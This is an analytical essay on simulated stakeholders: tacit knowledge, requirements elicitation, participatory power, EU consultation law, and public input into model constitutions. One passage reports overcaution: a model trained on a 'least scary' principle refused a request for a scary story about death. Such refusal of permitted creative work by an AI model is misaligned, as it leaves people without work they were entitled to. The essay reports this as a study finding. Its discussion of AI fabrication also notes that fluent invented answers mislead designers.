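The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term tacit knowledge, summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that something is wrong with a patient without being able to say how.

The case of sarcasm suggests that a model can learn some of what people can't explain. Few people could say how they recognise sarcasm, yet they write plenty of it, and a model can learn from the examples. This limits a simple argument against simulated stakeholders, which is that language models learn from text and so can't have learned what people can't write down. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly this argument and mentions crocheting and detecting sarcasm as skills that are hard to capture. The argument works only for knowledge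 that leaves too little trace in text. Whether knowledge leaves enough trace depends partly on why people haven't put it into words.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unsaid

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we can't say how, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in its activities.

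In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins explains that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what you need to know. He thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, but he can't foresee a way to do this for collective knowledge. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but they can't judge how much the finished product may vary and still be acceptable.

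A nurse's job probably involves all three. She knows nobody reads messages sent during the shift handover, but it doesn't occur to her to tell a designer. She notices a change in a patient's breathing before she can describe it. She knows how worried she has to be before her colleagues would think it right to wake a doctor. Collins says the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, because each requires contact with someone who has the knowledge. His first paper was about scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and he now thinks a lot of their tacit knowledge was merely relational.

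The idea of collective tacit knowledge is controversial. Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from dealing with one another, not that a group holds knowledge of its own. A design team doesn't need to settle this dispute, since on either view people acquire the knowledge through contact with others.

### What could a model have read?

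Models are most likely to supply relational knowledge. A fact that seems too obvious for one nurse to mention may appear in a training manual or in another nurse's complaint on a forum. A model trained on thousands of such accounts can describe many practices that a software designer has never heard of. It might bring up more of them in a short interview than a real nurse, who has to guess what the designer doesn't know.

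Some needs go unsaid so often that software can list them and ask about them. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewing program that first sorts details from existing website requirements into a tree, where "search", for example, branches into filters and sorting rules. The program then asks about branches that seem relevant and are still unexplored. Across 101 test scenarios, it uncovered up to 33% more of the hidden requirements than earlier programs did. All of those requirements came from written descriptions, so the test shows only that a good checklist can find needs that somebody has already put into words.

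Text is much less likely to contain relational knowledge that applies in only one place or that people have reasons to hide. A model can suggest that nurses take shortcuts, but it can't identify which rule the staff of a particular ward have quietly agreed to ignore.

Somatic knowledge is less of an obstacle than it seems, because designers seldom need the bodily skill itself. To write a sensible requirement about touchscreens, they need to know that nurses often wear gloves, which they can learn by reading. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that people can acquire new concepts from language alone as well as by seeing, tasting or grasping things. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that although a community's language depends on its members' bodies, an individual can learn the language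 without sharing that kind of body. By that reasoning, a model might talk competently about nursing without a body.

According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, earlier studies suggest that models struggle to judge how strongly isolated words relate to the senses and to movement, though fine-tuning on human ratings helps. A bigger difficulty for designers is that there is no writing about how a new device feels to use until someone has tried it.

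Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to find in text, as Collins and Thorne argue in *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026). According to the summary of their argument in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgements that form when small, closed groups of experts talk to each other, and models can't currently access those conversations. Workshop discussions may also produce knowledge that models can't access, which could help to explain why models reproduced so few of the requirements that a European health-data project had worked out over 18 months.

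Collins and Thorne, however, don't think the gap is permanent. They made up a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, and gave it to a panel of people and a panel of models. The two panels' answers differed starkly, but they expected the models' answers to match the people's before long. They attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down and formalising more of what they say to each other.

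A simulated stakeholder will usually answer even when text holds nothing useful on the question. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, observes that models produce fabrications as fluently as facts. A designer therefore can't tell from the tone of an answer whether it draws on a hundred nurses' accounts or none.

### Learning a trade's language by joining in

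Wittgenstein compared knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it. Most people use "game" correctly but would have trouble defining it, and a person has to hear a clarinet to know how it sounds. When the typographers in the UTOPIA project listed their tools and the order they used them in, Ehn felt that he had learned the kind of knowledge that people can state, like the height of Mont Blanc.

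Ehn uses Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, in which words get their meaning from the activity they are used in, to explain what was missing. A carpenter's list of tools might include a draw-knife, a trying plane and a marking gauge, but the names don't help a designer who doesn't understand the work. Knowing the rules of a trade mostly means recognising when somebody has done something correctly, and people learn this by taking part. He concludes that users should join in the design and, perhaps more importantly, that designers should join in the users' work. The project's mock-ups helped because typographers could use them much as they used their own tools.

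The two sides don't have to understand each other completely. Ehn borrows another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which children who know nothing about trains learn to play at trains from other children. The game means something different to them than to the children who taught them, but they can still play it together.

Ehn was arguing against designers who believed that a formal description could capture a skill, but language models don't work from formal descriptions. They learn how to use words from a huge number of examples, which is closer to how people learn the word "game" than to how they learn the height of a mountain. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning implicitly represented rules that affect a system's behaviour. So this part of Ehn's case doesn't count against simulation.

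Ehn's point about doing things together applies here. A designer who chats with a simulated typographer may pick up the vocabulary of page layout, but no typographer gets to try the new machine. Ehn admits that relying on traditional skills may hinder revolutionary designs, but he thinks these are rare.

### How interviewers notice what is missing

Requirements engineers often discover unspoken knowledge when they have trouble understanding something a person says. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes 34 interviews that one analyst conducted with 18 people who had ideas for new software. Eleven were specialists in fields such as art history and medicine, and seven were software engineers. The analyst picked out 232 remarks that had seemed ambiguous because he couldn't interpret them, could interpret them in two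 ways, or thought they conflicted with something he already knew.

Nearly all of these remarks revealed new knowledge. Only 9% of them in the interviews with engineers, and 4% in those with specialists, did not. One customer wanted an app to show where the next bus was as well as how soon it would arrive. The analyst couldn't see why until the customer explained that if traffic was holding up the bus, it might be better to go another way. Another customer mentioned fines for recycling incorrectly, which the analyst had never heard of but the customer's town did impose.

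Ferrari and colleagues judged the outcomes themselves and don't offer the figures as proof. They also define tacit knowledge broadly, as anything relevant that the customer knows but doesn't pass on. Most of what they found seems to be what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

A simulated customer can also make vague remarks and clarify them if the analyst asks. It might even give the explanation about traffic, since many people have written about late buses. But the real customer who mentioned fines was thinking of the rules in a particular town, and the analyst's question revealed them. A model has no particular town to draw on unless the prompt supplies one, so it makes up a clarification to fit the question.

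The same problem arises when the analyst misunderstands something without noticing. One woman wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement could change, because novelty relaxed her daughter. The analyst assumed that she meant the speed. He realised that she meant the direction only when she later described sequences of movements. A simulated mother could have accepted speed for the rest of the interview, because she had no real baby whose preferences could contradict it.

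Hesitation can also be informative. A physician who wanted software to identify diseases from patients' symptoms agreed with the analyst that its purpose was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. He then mentioned general practitioners who had prescribed the wrong medicine, which was a different problem. When the analyst pointed this out, he hesitated for ten seconds and decided that the main goal was to help those doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. He had apparently not known this when the interview began. A model would probably also revise its goal if challenged, but it might do so just as readily if the original goal had been right, and the analyst could conclude nothing from a "hmm" at the start of its reply.

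Interviewers miss many of these signals during the interview. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, found many further ambiguities by reviewing interviews afterwards. A team could review a simulated interview in the same way, but it would have no real person to ask the new questions.

Demonstration is the hardest signal to replace. Current models can operate software, so a simulated user could try a screen design and might find a button that doesn't work. But this would show how a model uses the screen, which may be quite different from how a tired nurse uses it.

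### Nineteen researchers interview a model

*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 19 qualitative researchers in the United States tried interviewing a simulated participant. Between March and June 2024, each researcher brought an anonymised transcript from one of their own recent studies and wrote a description of a participant. GPT-4-turbo then answered as that person. The prompt template included instructions to share "lived experiences and anecdotes" and avoid generic answers. After 30 to 45 minutes with the model, the researchers compared its answers with the transcript.

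Most of the researchers had been sceptical, but the model did better than they expected. One had studied older people in care homes, and the simulated resident's complaints about having no control over daily routines closely matched what real residents had told him. Others were impressed by how detailed the answers were.

After several more questions, the researchers began to notice what the model's answers lacked. The answers averaged more than 350 words, and one researcher, who felt overwhelmed by the detail, said, "There's a difference between detail and depth." A simulated gig worker mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" but gave too little context for the researcher to learn anything about safety. Real drivers went off on tangents, such as one about a car that broke down on a Saturday evening, and these were often useful. Another researcher said that her participants gradually recognised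 their routines and needs as they talked, whereas the model described them straight away, like a medical website.

One researcher interviewed occupational therapists who worked with Alzheimer's patients. At first the therapists gave the textbook answer that they tried not to separate people with dementia from everybody else. On the fourth day they admitted that they had to separate them for many activities. The researcher thought a model would give only the textbook answer. A team that relied on that answer might build scheduling software with no way to organise separate groups.

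The model also blended different people's views. In one interview about technology at work, the simulated worker praised benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. The model rarely objected to what a question implied, as real people sometimes did. One researcher had assumed that driving apps gave drivers too little information, and some real drivers told her they got all they needed.

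Kapania and colleagues list six fundamental limitations. The model's answers lack concrete substance, it is unclear whose viewpoint they represent, and the researcher has too much influence over them. The other three concern consent, the erasure of communities' own perspectives, and the standing of qualitative research.

The test was not neutral, because the researchers knew they were interviewing a model and had a professional interest in the outcome. They also had little practice in writing such prompts, and GPT-4-turbo is now an old model. A current one would probably produce a much better story about a car breaking down. It might even mention that care staff separate residents, if enough of them have written about doing so. But the therapists' admission was evidence about what they themselves did at work, while a model's version would only be a reason to ask them.

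### When the words come from real people

Models look much more useful when they work on what real people have said. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using a model to extract tacit knowledge from experts' conversations. This knowledge improved responses more than the experts' own explanations did, and it also helped novices learn better. This fits the example of sarcasm, because the experts couldn't fully explain their skill but had used it in the conversations, where the model could find it.

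The tool in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* does something similar for software. The researchers gave a model the transcripts of twelve interviews at a cybersecurity company, each about an hour long, and a list of the company's existing tools. The model inferred 104 requirements that nobody had stated. For example, team leaders were spending two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls, so the model proposed that software transcribe and check the recordings. Two of the company's experts judged most of the ideas useful and said that many were new. About half of their comments were complaints about missing technical detail.

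The experts rated how much time each idea would save. The researchers didn't ask the analysts how they would feel about software checking all their calls, and the paper leaves the question of what stakeholders would accept to future work. The model correctly identified a tedious task, but the analysts might well have had concerns about the solution.

Models can also help people express their own needs. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* reports an experiment in which 26 software students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a programming tool. GPT-4o then reworded them, using details such as the person's age and experience. Participants generally preferred the revisions. In 43% of cases they said that the revision had added something important that they hadn't stated, and in 35% that it helped them understand what they needed. They found errors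 in only seven revisions (5%), and the more experienced participants spotted six of these. Nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus.

These are good results, although the experiment couldn't show whether plausible suggestions uncovered wishes that participants already had or created new ones. Programming tools are also an easy subject for a model, because programmers write about them so often. But each participant could reject a revision that missed the point, and at least one said that a revision did miss it.

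### How far the argument reaches

Polanyi's remark is a weak objection to simulated stakeholders when many other people have written down what one person leaves unsaid. A hospital planning an AI assistant, for example, should ask a model what nurses elsewhere complain about, as long as it checks the answers with its own staff.

The objection is much stronger for facts about one ward, for secrets, and for physical experience of a device that nobody has used yet. For collective knowledge, its strength depends on the community. Programmers argue in public and in writing about what counts as acceptable work, so a model has probably absorbed a good deal of their judgement. The night staff of a small hospital settle such things by talking to each other, so the designers would probably have to spend a few nights on the ward to find out how worried a nurse there has to be before she wakes a doctor.

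## What power do people lose when a model answers for them?

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing real people with simulated ones would do harm even if the simulations were perfectly accurate. They describe three losses that come from leaving people out, so better models can't repair them. Two, the losses of representation and inclusion, concern power. The third is the loss of understanding between researcher and participant.

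### Speaking for people and sharing power with them

Agnew and colleagues take their idea of representation from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who defined it as acting "in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". An accurate simulation might act in people's interest, but responsiveness requires that people have some way to make their representative change what it does. In March 2018, for example, many social media users became more worried about privacy, and a model trained before then would have kept giving the old answers. A newer model would have given better ones, but the users couldn't have made anyone switch to it. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, notes that simulated people have no way to "see, sanction, or correct" the systems that stand in for them.

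This problem seems to come more from the arrangement than from the technology. A patient could instruct an AI delegate herself, read its statements and dismiss it if she wished. That would be more like having a lawyer than being simulated. Agnew and colleagues direct their criticism at the current proposals and suggest that participants could supervise their own substitutes. A team that followed this suggestion would need real patients again, though perhaps for less of their time.

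Inclusion means sharing power with the people concerned. Agnew and colleagues rely on Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked ways of involving citizens in public planning on an eight-rung ladder. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials put residents on a committee to win their support, or treat their objections as something to cure. Arnstein didn't regard these as participation. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), residents hear about the plan, answer a survey or get a few seats on a board, but officials can still ignore them. Residents have power over decisions only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), where they bargain with officials, take the main decisions or run the programme themselves.

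Arnstein placed attitude surveys on the consultation rung of her ladder. Even a perfect simulation of a survey would therefore imitate something only halfway up, and it could not rise higher because it includes nobody to share power with. Many busy patients would dispute the ladder's implication that more control is always better. Agnew and colleagues accept that people may want to give up their part in a project, but think developers should ask them first.

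### What a nurse can do about a plan she dislikes

Suppose the hospital wants its assistant to record the nurses' shift handovers and turn them into task lists. A nurse the developers consult can refuse to be recorded. She can tell them they are working on the wrong problem, because handovers go wrong when the ward is short of staff. She can talk to her colleagues and come back with thirty signatures. If the manager promises that the hospital will delete every recording after a week, she can remind him a month later and, if he has broken his promise, complain to the data protection authority.

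A real nurse's refusal has force only because other people must deal with it. When a simulated nurse refuses, the developers can change the prompt and run it again without telling anyone, even if the model can write everything a real nurse would say.

When a model takes the nurse's place, some of these powers pass to the developers and others disappear. Agnew and colleagues point out that a model won't report unethical conduct to a regulator or a newspaper. A current model with access to email could send such a report, but it wouldn't be the person the hospital had recorded. Some legal rights belong only to that person. According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, if an organisation based those decisions on the output of a high-risk AI system.

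The thirty signatures also matter because they show the manager how many nurses object. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation in city planning, observes that a simulated audience can suggest which questions people might ask about a project. But it can't show how many residents needed to ask them, and the city would need that number to know whether an omission matters.

The power to change the question may be the most valuable of these, since it affects everything that follows. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) distinguish the form of participation from its substance. A community that only reviews the results of a finished simulation has the form. To have the substance, it must help decide which scenarios to run, whose behaviour to model and which outcomes to measure. Luo and colleagues also want the community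 to have a formal way to contest what officials conclude from the results. A team that could meet these demanding conditions would often find it easier to ask people about the policy itself.

Luo and colleagues fear that simulations used in government will turn political questions into technical ones. How much a society owes immigrants, for example, is a matter for public debate, but a forecast of how immigrants will respond to a policy can look like a neutral finding. Officials who lack the skills to question the model may defer to it. The hospital's nurses know which manager made the promise, but if a government policy does harm, the developer, the agency that commissioned the simulation and the official who used it can each blame the others.

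### Trading places with a participant

Agnew and colleagues illustrate the loss of understanding with a laboratory test in which people compare two website designs on a scale from 1 to 7. When a participant clicks 2, the researcher interprets the answer by assuming that, in the participant's place, her own click there would express a preference. If an alien appeared in the laboratory and registered a 2 by bumping the mouse, the number would look normal, but the researcher would have no reason to think it expressed a preference.

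Agnew and colleagues admit that language models are not entirely alien to us, because the models learn from human writing. Researchers might therefore draw some careful conclusions about people from them. For instance, models tend to choose the first option on a list, which could be a sign that consumers do too. But Agnew and colleagues doubt that anyone can trade places with a model to any great extent, and they worry that its fluent language makes this easy to forget.

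However, a team that only wants to predict ratings can check the model's answers against real people's, as the toothpaste study did, without assuming anything about what a rating of 2 feels like. The argument is stronger when there are no human answers to check against, as is usually the case when a team is looking for new requirements.

Stakeholders also learn from designers. The UTOPIA typographers learned about computers while the designers learned about page layout. If the designers had worked with simulated typographers instead, the real ones would have learned nothing from the work.

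### When people had little power to begin with

Whether people lose any power when a simulation replaces them depends on the process, since many real participants can't change much anyway.

A crowd worker who compares two chatbot answers for a few cents can turn down the task, but usually has no say in what the chatbot is for. Replacing this worker with a model therefore removes very little power, and the larger loss is probably the income. Agnew and colleagues argue that the jobs people consider suitable for automation tend to be ones society already undervalues. A team could also respond to the workers' weak position by giving them more say.

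Someone who tries a prototype for an hour is in a similar position. She can say she hates it, but the developers decide how to respond. If a simulation accurately predicted her reactions and replaced her, she would lose a small fee and a chance to complain, which most people would hardly notice.

Consultation for show is harder to judge. If hospital managers have already decided, asking twenty patients for an hour each wastes the patients' time and makes the decision look more legitimate than it is. An openly labelled simulation would be more honest. But managers can lose control of a sham consultation. People find out about the plan, meet others who dislike it and may go to a newspaper. The union at the Örebro repair shop eventually stopped the planning system even though management's project groups had given it little influence. If management had consulted simulated repair workers instead,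 the real ones might not have heard about the system until it arrived.

People have much more power to lose when their own organisation can still say no to a system. Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, worked with a mental-health organisation in New Jersey whose staff, called peer specialists, have been through difficulties like those of the people they support. The organisation was interested in a recommendation system based on a language model. Sixteen peer specialists and ten service users discussed the idea in workshops that used comics, so that people could take part without much technical knowledge. They warned that the system might displace the authority of lived experience and that staff might gradually lose their skills.

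The researchers had deliberately left open whether the system should exist at all, and the peer specialists, who would be working with it, could repeat their warnings to the organisation. A good model might have come up with the same warnings, but a simulated specialist could not have gone back to the organisation with them.

The best defence of simulation here is that it often replaces something worse than a proper consultation. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a paper on simulating public judgement for legal purposes, recommends comparing the method with what would realistically happen without it, which might be no consultation or one taken over by commercial or political interests. American agencies have received millions of comments on proposed rules, many of them fake. According to the paper, the case for asking real people is still stronger when the stakes are high or a decision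 deeply affects a minority.

Like the argument from cost, this defence applies only to those who would otherwise consult nobody. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may choose simulation because real participation is "slower, more costly, or more resistant". But a consultation is often meant to reveal resistance, so resistance is a strange reason to avoid one.

### Why a simulated agreement binds nobody

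The hospital could also simulate its negotiations with the nurses' union over the handover recordings. One model plays management and another plays the union, and after a few rounds their exchange produces an agreement that the hospital may keep each recording for seven days.

When a model negotiates for nurses, no nurse has agreed to the result. A union's negotiator speaks for members who gave the union that authority and can usually replace its leaders. The model has no such authority, and it can't call a strike if the hospital keeps the recordings for a year. The managers can also rerun the negotiation with different prompts until it produces a thirty-day limit.

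The hospital can't depend on the agreement either. It wants one so that the nurses will cooperate, but nurses who never accepted it are free to object on the first night. This matters less for QUARE, whose agents settled how a self-driving car should process sensor data, because engineers could test that technical design. A person could authorise an AI agent to negotiate for them, but the agreement would then bind that person, and the agent would no longer be just a simulation.

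Simulated bargaining may still be useful practice for unions as well as employers. But an accurate simulation can weaken the people it simulates, and some of them might be safer if it were wrong about them. If the managers learn that the nurses would reluctantly accept thirty days, they have no reason to offer seven. *Cognitive Digital Twins* mentions employers who might simulate whether an employee would resign or join a union. Luo and colleagues describe a simulation of immigrants that could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport them.

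### Can a simulation satisfy a legal duty to consult?

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) is more sympathetic to AI advice than most critics of simulated stakeholders are. It proposes that language models, which draw on many human viewpoints without occupying any single one, might help people reason impartially about justice. Neuman accepts that simulated personas could help policymakers anticipate objections and identify groups that a proposal would affect differently. But people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government can't meet its obligation to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, a practice Neuman calls "technocratic ventriloquism".

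That argument is about legitimacy. The law in Europe is less consistent, because some rules require an organisation only to inform people or assess risks.

| Rule | What the organisation must do | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate" | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
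| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights | No; from 2 December 2027 |
| Directive 2002/14/EC | Inform and consult employees' representatives about certain decisions | Yes, through national law |
| German Works Constitution Act, section 87 | Obtain the works council's agreement on matters such as monitoring software | Yes |

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Partly because technical standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 26 and 27, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August. It also largely exempts systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly,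 but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

None of these rules mentions simulated people, so what follows is a reading of their wording and not settled law.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, comes closest to a general duty to consult. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to be risky. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of "data subjects or their representatives" where appropriate. Data subjects are identifiable human beings. A model's output is not their view, even if it matches, and they haven't chosen the model to represent them. The hospital might be able to skip the consultation lawfully, because "where appropriate" leaves it some discretion and the same paragraph protects commercial interests and security. But it probably couldn't run a simulation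 and record that it had sought its patients' views.

Paragraph 7 of the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires employers to tell both affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to the system. Telling a simulated nurse doesn't meet this requirement, but a hospital could comply fully by sending real nurses and their representatives a notice they have no chance to answer.

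Simulated stakeholders could most easily replace real ones under *Article 27* of the EU AI Act, which covers public bodies, private providers of public services and some banks and insurers. These organisations must list the groups a system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what will happen if something goes wrong, then report the result to a regulator. The article doesn't require them to speak to anyone in those groups. *Recital 96*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says only that they "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate. So an organisation could apparently list all the risks using simulated patients and still comply, provided the assessment was sound.

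Critics saw this weakness before the amendments. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, called involving stakeholders essential to these assessments. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) warned of a "tick box culture" and wanted discussion with affected groups. The July amendments don't add such a requirement. They do let an organisation reuse parts of its data protection assessment, so any views it actually collected under the GDPR could count here too. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard and that national authorities may go further.

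Workers have stronger rights, mostly from older laws. *Recital 92* states that the AI Act leaves in place employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers, including those in Directive 2002/14/EC. That directive defines consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue between the employer and the employees' representatives. An employer who only queries a model has not had that dialogue, however accurately it simulates the staff.

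German law goes further than the Swedish act of 1977, under which the employer usually has the last word. The Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that an employer can act on matters subject to codetermination only if the works council, which employees elect to represent them, agrees. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides. These matters include software that monitors employees. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that the courts apply the rule to any software that could be used for monitoring, even if the employer has no plans to use it that way. The council can also call in outside experts on AI at the employer's expense, according to the CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel.

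Under these rules, a simulated works council would help an employer only to prepare for the meeting with the real one. But the rules don't cover every use of AI. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that a project may require information, consultation or full codetermination, depending on what the system does and how the employer intends to use it. In 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a works council's complaint about a company that had encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) explains that use was voluntary, the employees had private accounts and the company hadn't installed the program on its devices. A German hospital that invited its nurses to try a public chatbot might not need the council's consent, but one that installed a recorder for their handovers almost certainly would.

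## Can simulated publics help write the rules for general-purpose models?

A hospital can list the people its assistant will affect, but the company behind a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude can't, because people use the model for almost anything. The model's stakeholders are the public, and its specification is a written set of behaviour rules like OpenAI's Model Spec.

Consulting the public about rules can be very slow. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultations led to a formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. A company that keeps revising its rules can't wait that long, so it may be tempted to use a model to simulate the public's views instead.

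### How a written rule enters training

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters pick the better of two answers, over and over. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' values enter the model through thousands of separate choices, and nobody has to write those values down.

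In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published Constitutional AI, a method that used a model instead of human raters to judge which answers were less harmful. People still judged which answers were more helpful. In this method, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers, each time following an instruction such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy".

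*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a list of principles has the advantage of being easier for the public to read and debate than the choices of crowd workers. But people who can read the principles can't necessarily change them, and a small group of developers chose them.

### Is AI feedback a simulated stakeholder?

Agnew and colleagues include AI feedback among their substitution proposals. In these, a model has to fill a participant's role by simulating how people think, decide or feel, which AI feedback clearly does. Bai and colleagues recommended it as a way to spare people the "rather unsavory work" of tricking models into producing harmful text.

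AI feedback is less clearly a simulation of anyone. Nobody prompts the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a rater from Ohio. It applies a written instruction, and the human raters it replaces also applied instructions they had little say over. When the instruction is about privacy, it seems unfair to call the model a simulated participant.

Some principles, however, do require a simulation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reprints the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude at the time. One principle tells the model to choose the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to "a non-western audience". To follow it, a model has to predict how billions of people in very different countries would react, and none of them can correct the prediction. Agnew and colleagues' label is fair here. Vague principles cause a milder version of this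 problem, since a model choosing the "most acceptable" answer needs some idea of who must accept it.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, also had members of the public write a constitution. In 2023 they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people already familiar with generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted more spam.

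Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add one. There were 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes in total. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Some current models can, so that statement would now be a real choice for voters.

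Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, came from multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement. About 86% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.67, so it would fail to meet the cut-off of 0.723. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and not because of any theory about how much agreement a rule needs.

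*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, because a sizeable minority could block a rule that most people wanted. But a minority couldn't get its own rule adopted, and statements that divided the groups were left out. For example, the constitution contains neither the statement that put the common good before individual rights nor the one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. On such questions the model relies on whatever else it learned in training.

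The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model given the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and maths. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and harmless. But on political survey questions, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give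 an opinion. A company that trained a model to reproduce Americans' opinions would therefore probably not have produced the model the public asked for in its rules.

Some of the other changes look like accidents. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and the model refused when a researcher asked for a very scary story about death. Whoever suggested the rule may have been thinking of threatening machines, not fiction. The procedure gave participants no chance to see how the model applied their rules and then revise them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on constitutions, also pointed out.

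### Rankings from nineteen countries

OpenAI already had a set of rules, the Model Spec, and wanted to know whether people agreed with them. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec itself. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking.

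A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If so, some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than a match between the written rules and people's preferences.

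OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested which brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher realised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But no researcher could read every response if a million people took part.

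OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt. According to a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It did not adopt a proposal to allow tailored political content, and it put off allowing erotica for adults even though participants supported it. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on some points, since someone comparing four answers isn't thinking about what happens when a political campaign requests a million of them. However, it didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood them.

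Simulation also affected which answers participants could choose from. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a model first generated different viewpoints on each prompt and then wrote answers to match them. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but they ranked only answers based on the model's viewpoints.

*CoVal* is a dataset of those criteria, about 15,000 of them for 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request for relevant Islamic context, which the core version omits.

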